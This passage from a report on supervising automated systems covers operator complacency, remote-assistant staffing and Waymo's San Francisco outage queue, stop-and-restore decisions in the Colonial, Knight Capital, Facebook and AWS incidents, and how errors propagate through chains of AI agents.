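Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while software watched the gauges. The software corrected most malfunctions, and people had to catch the ones it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose software stayed equally reliable missed far more of its failures than people whose software alternated between more and less reliable periods. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was.

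*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a closely related experiment on 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The software always caught 14 of them for some people and nine for others, and for the rest it switched between the two rates. People whose software switched rates were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among people whose software was constant. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant software missed two malfunctions or seven. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant software improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

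No control room would accept software that misses one malfunction in eight. Later experiments used more realistic automation that failed only once over three sessions. People monitored these reliable systems poorly, and got worse as they gained experience.

### When more automation fails

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if its software did more of a task or took over later steps, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing information. For each experiment they calculated a correlation, from −1 to 1, showing how consistently an outcome rose or fell as automation increased.

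| Outcome | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24, just short of statistical significance |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once software went from analysing information to choosing actions. If that holds in control rooms, operators will be better prepared for the failure of software that only groups alarms than for the failure of software that also decides how to respond to them.

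The individual experiments had conflicting results, and only some of them tested what happened after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also questioned how far the benefits of transparency extend in nuclear control rooms, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so researchers should draw design principles from observing complex work. Their argument is a good reason not to treat −0.34 as a forecast for a grid control room, but it isn't evidence that operators there would recover any better.

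### Keeping operators ready

A company can keep operators alert without making its safety software less reliable, by planting harmless test faults at unpredictable times or handing a task back to people for short periods. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people who took over a task after ten minutes of automation did it about as well as before, but skills can fade over months.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts and must leave their desks during breaks. The assistants answer requests from the trucks, so they do not have to watch a screen the whole time, but a quiet night shift could still dull their attention.

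Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has its remote assistants answer requests that cars send in ambiguous situations, rather than watch the cars. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the average reply takes "a matter of seconds", and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car. Waymo's assistants therefore don't have to stay vigilant for rare failures. But each of them handles one car's request at a time, so someone else has to notice when hundreds of requests come from the same power failure.

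### How many systems one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who studied the control of robots, proposed a simple estimate. Neglect time is how long a system can run before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. The number of systems one person can supervise, called the fan-out, is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

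If each robot runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the operator can help ten others while the first one runs, for a fan-out of 11. If trouble cuts that neglect time to 1 minute, the fan-out falls to 2, and a company with 11 robots needs six operators instead of one. Trouble usually makes each interaction longer as well. If every robot needed 3 minutes of help after 1 minute alone, an operator could properly supervise only one.

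The estimate is an upper limit, because it assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced and that the operator never rests. It also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand each new situation, unless the designer counts that as interaction. Adding 30 seconds for this would reduce the first example from 11 robots to 7.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. One person can supervise 43 cars only if each car's neglect time is at least 42 times its interaction time. If a typical request took 30 seconds, each car could ask for help no more than about once every 21 minutes. The true load may be lighter, since some cars are off the road and Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. By comparison, China long required about one remote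 operator for every three vehicles, according to the website Human Progress, although it has since loosened the rule.

Outsiders can't check Waymo's ratio because they don't know how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often this happens. Even with that figure, outsiders could not have used an average from ordinary days to predict what happened in San Francisco.

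### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. It had adopted the confirmation rule as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the rule had worked in smaller outages.

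Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
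| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about a car blocking the way to a fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

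Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were not at dark signals, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 manual retrievals by Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks. The article's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count each stop as a separate car.

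The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average during this period. In a similar but smaller incident in the city on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

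Waymo blames the surge in requests for the slow replies to cars and the slow answers on the hotline, according to a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The company has not published how many requests were waiting or how long they waited.

Other causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. More assistants could not have helped a car that had lost its connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue could have made delays compound. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered.

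### How a queue gets out of control

A hypothetical company has 800 robotaxis and 20 assistants. Each assistant needs 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs help about once every 40 minutes, so the assistants receive about 20 requests a minute and are busy half the time.

If those requests are unrelated, more than 40 will arrive in the same minute only about once a month, and the assistants can answer the excess a minute later. If the power fails, however, every car starts sending a request about once every 13 minutes. Sixty requests then arrive each minute, 20 more than the assistants can answer. After half an hour, 600 are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer.

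The delay also outlasts the surge. Even if requests immediately fell back to 20 a minute, the assistants would still need half an hour to clear the backlog. That may be partly why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. A real queue could grow faster than the one in this example, because a stopped car holds up other cars, which then send their own requests.

The half-hour surge barely changes the average workload. It adds 1,200 requests to the day's usual 28,800, which raises the share of the day that assistants spend busy from 50% to 52%. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the company had too many assistants. An average predicts staffing needs well when requests are independent, because they rarely bunch together by chance, but requests that share a cause bunch together every time it occurs. The same applies to requests for human approval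 from AI agents.

Markey's report examined a different delay, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an assistant. Waymo's figures were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, and companies' disclosed averages ranged from about 100 to 300. A 15-minute wait in the hypothetical queue is 3,600 times as long as Waymo's slower signal delay, and moving every assistant to the United States would not shorten the wait. No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to the report, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate it.

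### Reserve staff, priorities and fewer requests

This table compares three ways the invented company could respond to its surge, each starting 15 minutes in, when 300 requests are already waiting.

| Response | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a car that asks then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Ten more assistants | 300 | 5 minutes |
| Urgent requests, 3 a minute, go first | 600 | Seconds if urgent, 16 minutes if not |
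| Cars send half as many requests | 150 | About 4 minutes |

Ten reserve assistants increase capacity to 60 requests a minute, which stops the queue from growing but doesn't shorten it. To prevent a queue, they would have to start immediately, so the company would need them on site and ready, with nothing to do on most days. They would also have to be qualified. Waymo's assistants, for example, must pass a certification test for each type of request they handle. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that Waymo gave no numbers.

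Priority rules determine which requests wait, but they add no capacity. In the example, putting urgent requests first delays everyone else by about a minute and could save an ambulance 15 minutes. Urgent requests are hard to identify, because a car stopped at a junction may not be able to detect that it is blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software. A Waymo representative would not commit to that at the hearing, though the company has set up a form of triage. Priority also depends on position, because answering the last of five robotaxis stuck in a line achieves nothing, while freeing the front one may let all of them move.

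Reducing requests works best in this example, and applying the rule from the start would have prevented the queue. Waymo has also chosen this approach. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars more context so they send fewer requests. The shared cause that makes a surge dangerous also allows one answer to serve hundreds of cars, but if staff mark the wrong region, the mistake affects every car in it.

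Fewer confirmations also mean fewer human checks. Waymo hasn't said how often assistants stopped a car from crossing dangerously, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up. But those checks were not perfect. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

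A company can also run fewer cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when the assistants are overstretched. This is a form of load shedding, and it works best when done early. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, by which time many cars were already waiting.

A system's behaviour while it waits for an operator also matters. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A car that instead waits in a traffic lane blocks traffic until someone answers. Pulling over may be harder in a crowded city, where hundreds of robotaxis could need a space at once, so designers should test it with the whole fleet and not just one car.

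### What workload measures miss

Researchers often measure workload by asking people to rate it. The best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Singh, Tiwari and Singh used it in an experiment on complacency with 120 non-pilots. Researchers can also give people a small extra task and see how much their performance on it drops, or record physical signs such as heart rate and pupil size. Companies more often measure how much of a shift people spend busy.

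A single workload rating for a whole shift, like any other average, can hide a short period of overload. Suppose an operator's workload is 20 out of 100 for seven and a half hours and 95 for the last half hour. The average over time is about 25, which suggests an easy shift. The operator might mainly remember the last half hour and report a much higher number. A manager couldn't tell from either number when the operator became overloaded.

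A low workload rating can also mean that the operator has stopped paying attention. Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation tended to go with lower workload but poorer situation awareness. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some also recorded many more glances away from the road. A control room could supplement ratings by recording where operators look and how long they take to detect a planted fault.

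During a surge, busy time does not show how far demand exceeds capacity, because it cannot go above 100%. The assistants in the invented example would be fully busy whether 41 or 400 requests arrived each minute. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and both could look normal while cars waited 15 minutes to reach an assistant. To detect a surge, a company has to measure the queue every minute, along with the longest wait and the share of requests that come from one area or concern one type of problem.

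A staffing plan also has to count work that falls to other people. Waymo's figures for its own staff would not include the time San Francisco's dispatchers spent on hold. A California law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

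## Stopping the spread and restoring service

An operator who catches a cascade in time still has to choose how to respond. Any action strong enough to stop a failure also changes the load, data or power that other systems receive, so the wrong choice can spread the failure further.

### Six ways to intervene

| Action | What it stops | What it costs | How quickly it works | How it can make matters worse |
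|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | All its output, right or wrong | All its useful work, often for much longer than the stop itself took | Seconds for software, minutes for a pipeline | Other systems may need the one that stopped |
| Isolate part of it | Spread across one connection | Whatever normally crosses that connection | Seconds, if someone can do it remotely | Load moves to the remaining parts |
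| Shed load | Overload | Service to the users it turns away | Seconds, though a backlog takes longer to clear | Too small a cut causes harm without ending the overload |
| Disable an automatic function | Software that keeps repeating a harmful action | Protection against the faults it was built for | Seconds, once someone knows which function to disable | A real fault goes uncorrected |
| Reverse a change | A fault that the change introduced | Whatever the change had improved | Minutes to hours | The older version may contain the fault |
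| Take manual control | Wrong automatic decisions | Staff time and much of the usual output | Minutes to hours | People are slower and may lack readings |

Operators can often pause a system quickly but need longer to restart it. Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021, after criminals had encrypted some of its computers, the company stopped all 5,500 miles of its pipeline. Its chief executive told Congress that the shutdown took about 15 minutes (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). The company could not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, and the delay saw panic buying and fuel shortages.

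Isolation can cut off equipment that still works. In October 2021 a maintenance command accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. According to Facebook (2021), its smaller sites, which give other computers the addresses of its servers, were set to withdraw from service if they lost contact with the data centres. This rule was sensible for one site with a bad connection, but that day every site lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's servers.

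An operator who sheds load has to cut far more than the original excess. In Google's example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because by then only a small fraction of the servers are working. If that fraction is 10%, the load has to fall to about 1,000. If every server crashes as soon as it restarts, Google suggests admitting perhaps 1% of traffic, and dropping the least important requests first if the software can distinguish them.

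Disabling an automatic function can help when that function is removing capacity. If half of a service's servers are still starting up and health-checking software is about to kill the other half for being overloaded, Google suggests turning the checks off until all the servers are running. Someone then has to remember to turn the checks back on. In August 2003, the analyst at MISO forgot to do this with a different program.

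Reversing a change is a natural early choice, since people cause many cascades. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that engineers' errors caused about 45% of the 22 metastable failures that Huang and colleagues studied. Reversal is quickest when the change is recent. Microsoft's engineers had to build a new update to reverse a change from July.

Running a system manually takes many more people than are usually on shift when it is automated. Colonial Pipeline returned some local lines to manual operation within hours, but employees had to collect readings along the pipeline by hand and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it.

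### Acting before the cause is known

When Colonial's staff found the ransom note just before 5 a.m., they did not know how the attackers had got in or how far they had reached. The control centre supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down anyway, to keep the malicious software away from the computers that run it. Employees began the shutdown at about 5:55 and finished by 6:10. If the attack was still spreading, waiting for a diagnosis would have given it more time to reach those computers.

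Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes Blount telling Congress that "even a one percent chance" of criminals reaching the control system was reason enough to shut down. As with an alarm threshold, whether that is right depends on how much harm each choice could do. At 1%, a shutdown is justified only if the harm from criminals reaching the system would be more than 100 times the harm from shutting down. That is plausible for a pipeline moving 100 million gallons of fuel a day, but Blount was defending his own company's decision, and his written testimony doesn't estimate either harm.

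Acting without a diagnosis is reasonable when the action helps, or at least does little harm, under every plausible explanation. Suppose the operator of the invented shop sees an overloaded database and cannot tell whether the cause is retries, a genuine rush of customers or a failing disk. Refusing half of the payment requests relieves the database in all three cases. Restarting the database would clear the queue, but it is riskier because it also empties the cache, which slows the database for a while, and a failing disk may not come back at all. Google advises engineers to find the source of a cascade before restarting anything, and to try the restart on a few servers first.

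Stopping a system can also be dangerous. An operator can halt a payment service but not an aircraft in flight, and a chemical plant that shuts off its cooling water to contain a leak may overheat a reactor. Designers of such systems have to work out beforehand which reduced state is safe, such as a reactor running at low power with its cooling on. Even a partial measure may have side effects that operators need to watch, as the Spanish and French operators found when their remedy for oscillations raised the voltage.

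### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at the brokerage Knight Capital took an action that would have helped only if they were right about the cause. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares, which disabled this check, and did not retest Power Peg.

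In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading began on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting them.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

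Senior staff noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display that limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one was coming from.

While the router was still connected to the market, the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers that had it. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so they began to fail like the eighth. If the router spread its orders evenly, the faulty function had been receiving one in eight marked orders and now received all of them. Comparing the servers would have given the team a reason not to remove the software, because the servers with it were working and the one without it was not.

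In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute, and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted orders whichever version of the software was at fault. It would also have interrupted legitimate orders, but that would have cost far less than letting the unwanted orders continue. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Even with such guidance, a five-minute delay would have cost the firm about $50 million at the average rate of loss, so a failure this fast also requires an automatic limit. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving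 the router with those entering it, which could have exposed the fault almost at once.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A cascade can continue after engineers repair the original fault, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on the night of 19 October 2025. The company described the incident in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025).

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Computers find it through a record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One program regularly draws up a plan of which machines the record should point to, and three independent copies of a second program apply the plans. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's record, so it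 replaced a newer plan with an old one. Meanwhile another copy had finished applying the newest plan and was deleting old ones, including the one the slow copy had just applied. The deletion emptied the record and left the system in an inconsistent state in which no copy could apply another plan, so a person had to repair it.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | The address record empties, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
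| 20 October, 00:38 | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS as the source |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair important internal tools |
| 02:25 | Engineers have restored the DNS records, but the system that manages servers cannot catch up |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting parts of the server manager |
| 05:28 | The server manager recovers, and a backlog of network settings begins to move |
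| 06:52 | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off the load balancers' automatic failover |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed again |
| 11:23 | Engineers start to relax the limits on requests |
| 13:50 | Customers can rent new servers normally |
| 14:09 | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

AWS does not say when it detected the first fault, only that its teams engaged immediately. Diagnosis took 50 minutes and full repair another 107. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 02:40, but the wider disruption lasted until 14:20, almost 12 hours after the repair. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

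Most of that delay began in the server manager. It holds a lease, a temporary record of control, on every physical server that AWS uses for rented machines, and it needs DynamoDB to keep the leases current. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Customers' existing machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added work to the queue, so the manager stayed busy without making progress, much like the shop's database during the retries.

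AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines at 04:14. The restarts emptied the queues, and all the leases were back 74 minutes later. If someone had written and tested that procedure beforehand, the engineers might have saved much of the 109 minutes before the restarts. Caution was still reasonable, since a careless restart could have caused another failure.

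The recovery then caused another problem. New machines started before their network settings arrived, so they failed and then passed the health checks run by the load balancers, which share traffic among machines. Each failure took healthy equipment out of service. The extra checks slowed the checking system until it triggered automatic failover, which removed more capacity. Customers had seen connection errors since 05:30. Monitoring detected the failing checks 82 minutes later, and engineers switched off automatic failover 2 hours and 44 minutes after that.

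Switching off automatic failover brought the healthy equipment back and ended the errors, but for four and a half hours the load balancers could not automatically move traffic away from a zone with a real fault. The engineers accepted that risk to stop the immediate harm, and turned failover back on only once new machines were starting normally. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This would slow a mistaken failover without leaving customers unprotected against real faults.

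Another automatic repair caused the longest delay. Some clusters in Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, tried to replace their machines when their login credentials expired. No new machines were available, so the clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of stuck clusters from growing at 06:45, but did not restore the last ones until 04:05 the next morning, more than 28 hours after the address record emptied.

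### Bringing service back in order

These cases suggest a restoration order for an overloaded service:

1. Stop repeated requests.
2. Restore the systems that others depend on.
3. Readmit load in steps.
4. Confirm recovery from the user's side.

Dealing with repeated requests comes first because they can keep a metastable failure going and use up any capacity that engineers restore. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. After a long enough surge, the backlog keeps growing even when demand returns to 30, because the server spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered.

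Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticise the standard response, shedding customers' requests, because it does not address retries. In their example, making callers wait longer after each failed attempt removes the problem. Answering original requests before retries also removes it, without the extra waiting. Both methods need software prepared in advance. Without it, they note, companies have repeatedly had to stop live failures by restarting the system or cutting off communication.

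A dependency map gives most of the order in which to restore services. Google points out that repairing a storage system usually also repairs the services that depend on it, while work on those services achieves little until storage is back. At AWS, the order was DNS, the database, the server manager, the network settings and finally the load balancers. If two systems each need the other to start, operators need a way to start one alone, perhaps with a saved copy of the data it would normally request.

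Load then has to return gradually. Suppose the shop's engineers have undone the faulty release and restarted the database. The database can handle 900 lookups a second with a full cache, but only 250 now that the cache is empty. Every five minutes of traffic raises that capacity by 150 lookups a second until it is back at 900. Customers want to make 500 payments a second, the usual 300 plus 200 from people who have been waiting.

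If the engineers admit all the customers at once, the database receives 250 more lookups each second than it can answer. After two seconds, a new lookup waits two seconds, which is the checkout page's limit. The page starts retrying, up to three times per payment, and within ten seconds the database is receiving 2,000 lookups a second. Even with a full cache, it could answer fewer than half of those, so the service collapses again and the engineers have to shut the customers out.

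Turning retries off would not be enough by itself, since 500 lookups a second still exceed 250 and impatient customers would press the button again. But with retries off, the engineers can let customers in as the cache fills:

| Minutes after restart | Payments admitted each second | Lookups the database can answer | Payments held back each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| 5 to 10 | 350 | 400 | 150 |
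| From 10 | 500 | 550 | 0 |

Everyone can pay after ten minutes. The waiting page should keep people's place in line, or they will reload it and create repeated requests of their own. If replies slow down after a step, the engineers should return to the previous step before the queue grows.

Physical equipment also limits how fast load can return. During Facebook's outage, power use fell by tens of megawatts at each of its data centres, and its engineers feared that a sudden rise could endanger electrical systems as well as caches. The engineers brought services back gradually, as they had practised in drills.

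For the last step, engineers need to test the service by doing what customers do. From 06:21 on the morning of the AWS outage, new machines were starting successfully, but many had to wait for a working network connection. Starting a machine and connecting to it from outside would have revealed the problem, whereas counting successful starts would have made the service look like it was recovering well.

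### Who may order a stop

An order to stop has to come from someone who is present and can judge the situation in the time available. At Colonial, a supervisor in the control centre gave the order. Blount says anyone in the company, from himself to field operators, may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk.

Such a rule is hard to use because a stop causes an immediate, visible loss, while nobody sees the disaster it prevents. A cautious operator can therefore look wasteful. The managers who judge the decision may also be responsible for sales or production. At Milford Haven, staff kept the refinery unit running until it exploded.

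The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), written after the 2003 North American blackout, includes a recommendation to shield operators from liability or retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. To avert the wider blackout, FirstEnergy's operators would have had to cut off customers deliberately. Few people would do that on their own judgement if they expected to lose their job or face a lawsuit. The protection applies only to operators who follow approved guidelines, so someone has to write guidelines that fit the emergency before it happens.

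A useful guideline names a condition the operator can see and an action that needs no further approval. Knight's might have read, "If the router sends more shares to the market than customers ordered, disconnect it, then inform the head of trading." Afterwards, reviewers should judge the decision by what the operator could have known at the time, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

Restarting a system should require more evidence than stopping it, and usually a different person. One operator's suspicion may justify a stop, but checks are needed to establish that the system is safe to run again. Commercial pressure to restart also grows with every hour of lost business. Colonial searched its systems for malicious software before it restarted the pipeline.

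Giving many employees the authority to stop a system can harm people outside the company. Colonial's shutdown left drivers without fuel, and an employee acting on a rumour could have caused the same shortage. One compromise is to let anyone stop the equipment they work on, and let the control-room supervisor stop the whole system. The company should count the stops and near misses each year. If nobody has used the authority despite several near misses, employees may not believe they have it.

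### Controls that work when the main network is down

An operator with the authority to stop a system also needs a control that still works during the failure. In Facebook's 2021 outage, engineers usually reached the data centres through the network that had failed, and their separate backup access was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed their entry and the equipment was hard to modify even by hand. Angelique Medina of Cisco said Facebook could probably have avoided losing access to the tools it needed for the repair (PBS's *Facebook blames massive outage on error during routine maintenance*).

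AWS had a milder version of the problem. Its engineers could not continue the recovery until the 01:15 fixes repaired their internal tools. Some customers could not sign in to the console that controls their rented machines, and until 02:40 none could open a support case. The support site had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass the system that checks customers' accounts if that system stopped responding. But the account system kept responding with invalid answers, so the site blocked legitimate users.

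A company can start with the few actions its operators must always be able to take, such as stopping the system, isolating a site, refusing load and speaking to one another. It should ask what happens to each one if the main network, its DNS and its login service all fail together. The backup for each action needs its own connection and power, accounts stored on the equipment itself, and telephone numbers and instructions on paper. If stopping the system protects lives, it should also have a physical switch that works without any network. Staff should agree with the guards in advance on how to get into locked buildings at night.

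An attacker could use any backup route to break in. Joseph Blount, who was Colonial Pipeline's chief executive during the 2021 attack, believes that the criminals entered the company's network through an old remote-access profile that was not supposed to be in use. Facebook concluded that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. A company that keeps an emergency route should make someone responsible for it, raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it, and delete it once its replacement is working.

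## Supervising AI agents that pass work to one another

AI agents can pass a mistake down a whole chain while each one reports success, much like the pricing system that accepted a faulty exchange rate. To catch the mistake, an operator has to judge what the agents wrote, which is hard because language models write just as fluently when they are wrong.

The path of the work can also change from one job to the next, because an agent may choose its tools and partners as it goes. A dependency map made for one job can therefore be wrong for the next. In the invented shop, by contrast, a payment always goes from the checkout page to the payment service and then to the database. Xing and Lin add that agents' outputs vary when they repeat the same task, so an operator who reruns a failed job may get the right answer without learning anything about the failure.

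*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on people who work with AI. It describes how errors and uncertainty can grow as one agent's output becomes another's input, which makes failures hard to detect and attribute. The agents also produce many plausible intermediate results, which gives people more to check.

### One wrong figure, three agents

A hypothetical chain of 60 cafés uses three AI agents to buy water filters. A researcher finds out how much water each filter can treat, a planner works out how many filters the cafés need, and a purchasing agent orders them. Each café uses 30,000 litres of water a year. The American manufacturer rates its filters for 300 gallons, or about 1,136 litres, so the cafés need about 1,600 filters a year. The researcher mistakenly reports the rating as 300 litres, so the planner calculates that the cafés need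 6,000 filters, and the purchasing agent orders that many.

| Time | What the record contains | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Tool call: the researcher opens the data sheet, which gives "300 gal" | The source was right |
| 09:03 | Message to the planner: "Each filter lasts 300 litres, according to the manufacturer" | The unit changed here |
| 09:04 | Tool call: the planner divides 1,800,000 litres by 300 | The sum is right, but the planner never opened the data sheet |
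| 09:05 | Message to the purchasing agent: "Confirmed annual requirement: 6,000 filters" | Nobody confirmed anything, and the figure of 300 has disappeared |
| 09:06 | Request to a human buyer, who approves it after four seconds | The buyer saw the price but not last year's order |
| 09:07 | Tool call: the purchasing agent orders 6,000 filters for £60,000 | The order matches the request exactly |

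A company that kept only the final order would probably blame the purchasing agent, which did what it was asked. With only the messages, the company could trace the mistake to the researcher but could not see that the data sheet was in gallons. It needs to keep both the tool's result and the message that followed, so that it can compare them and find the mistake. It also needs a copy of the data sheet as it was at 09:02, because the manufacturer may change the page later.

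Each message should carry an identifier and a list of the earlier messages and results that the agent had received. The list narrows the search for an error's source, although it doesn't prove which items the agent used. If agents also passed on each figure with a reference to its source, the purchasing agent's request would still have pointed to the data sheet.

A simple check could have stopped the order without finding the mistake. If the cafés bought 1,550 filters last year, software could hold any order for more than twice that number. A second agent that reviewed only the planner's message would be less useful, because the arithmetic was correct. To find the mistake, it would have to open the data sheet itself.

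*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's views and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, so adding reviewers can remove right answers as well as wrong ones.

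The record may also stop when work passes to another company. If the purchasing agent belonged to the filter supplier, the cafés' record would end at 09:05, much as a trace ends at a supplier's system.

### Why groups of agents fail

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts the failures of groups of agents into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks for building such groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the taxonomy's three broad categories, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists many of the 14 types.

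| Category | What goes wrong | One of its types | How it might look at the cafés |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents depart from their task or role, or don't know when to stop | Repeating a step | The researcher looks up the same filter over and over |
| Misalignment between agents | Coordination breaks down | Failing to ask for clarification | The planner receives "300" without a unit and assumes litres |
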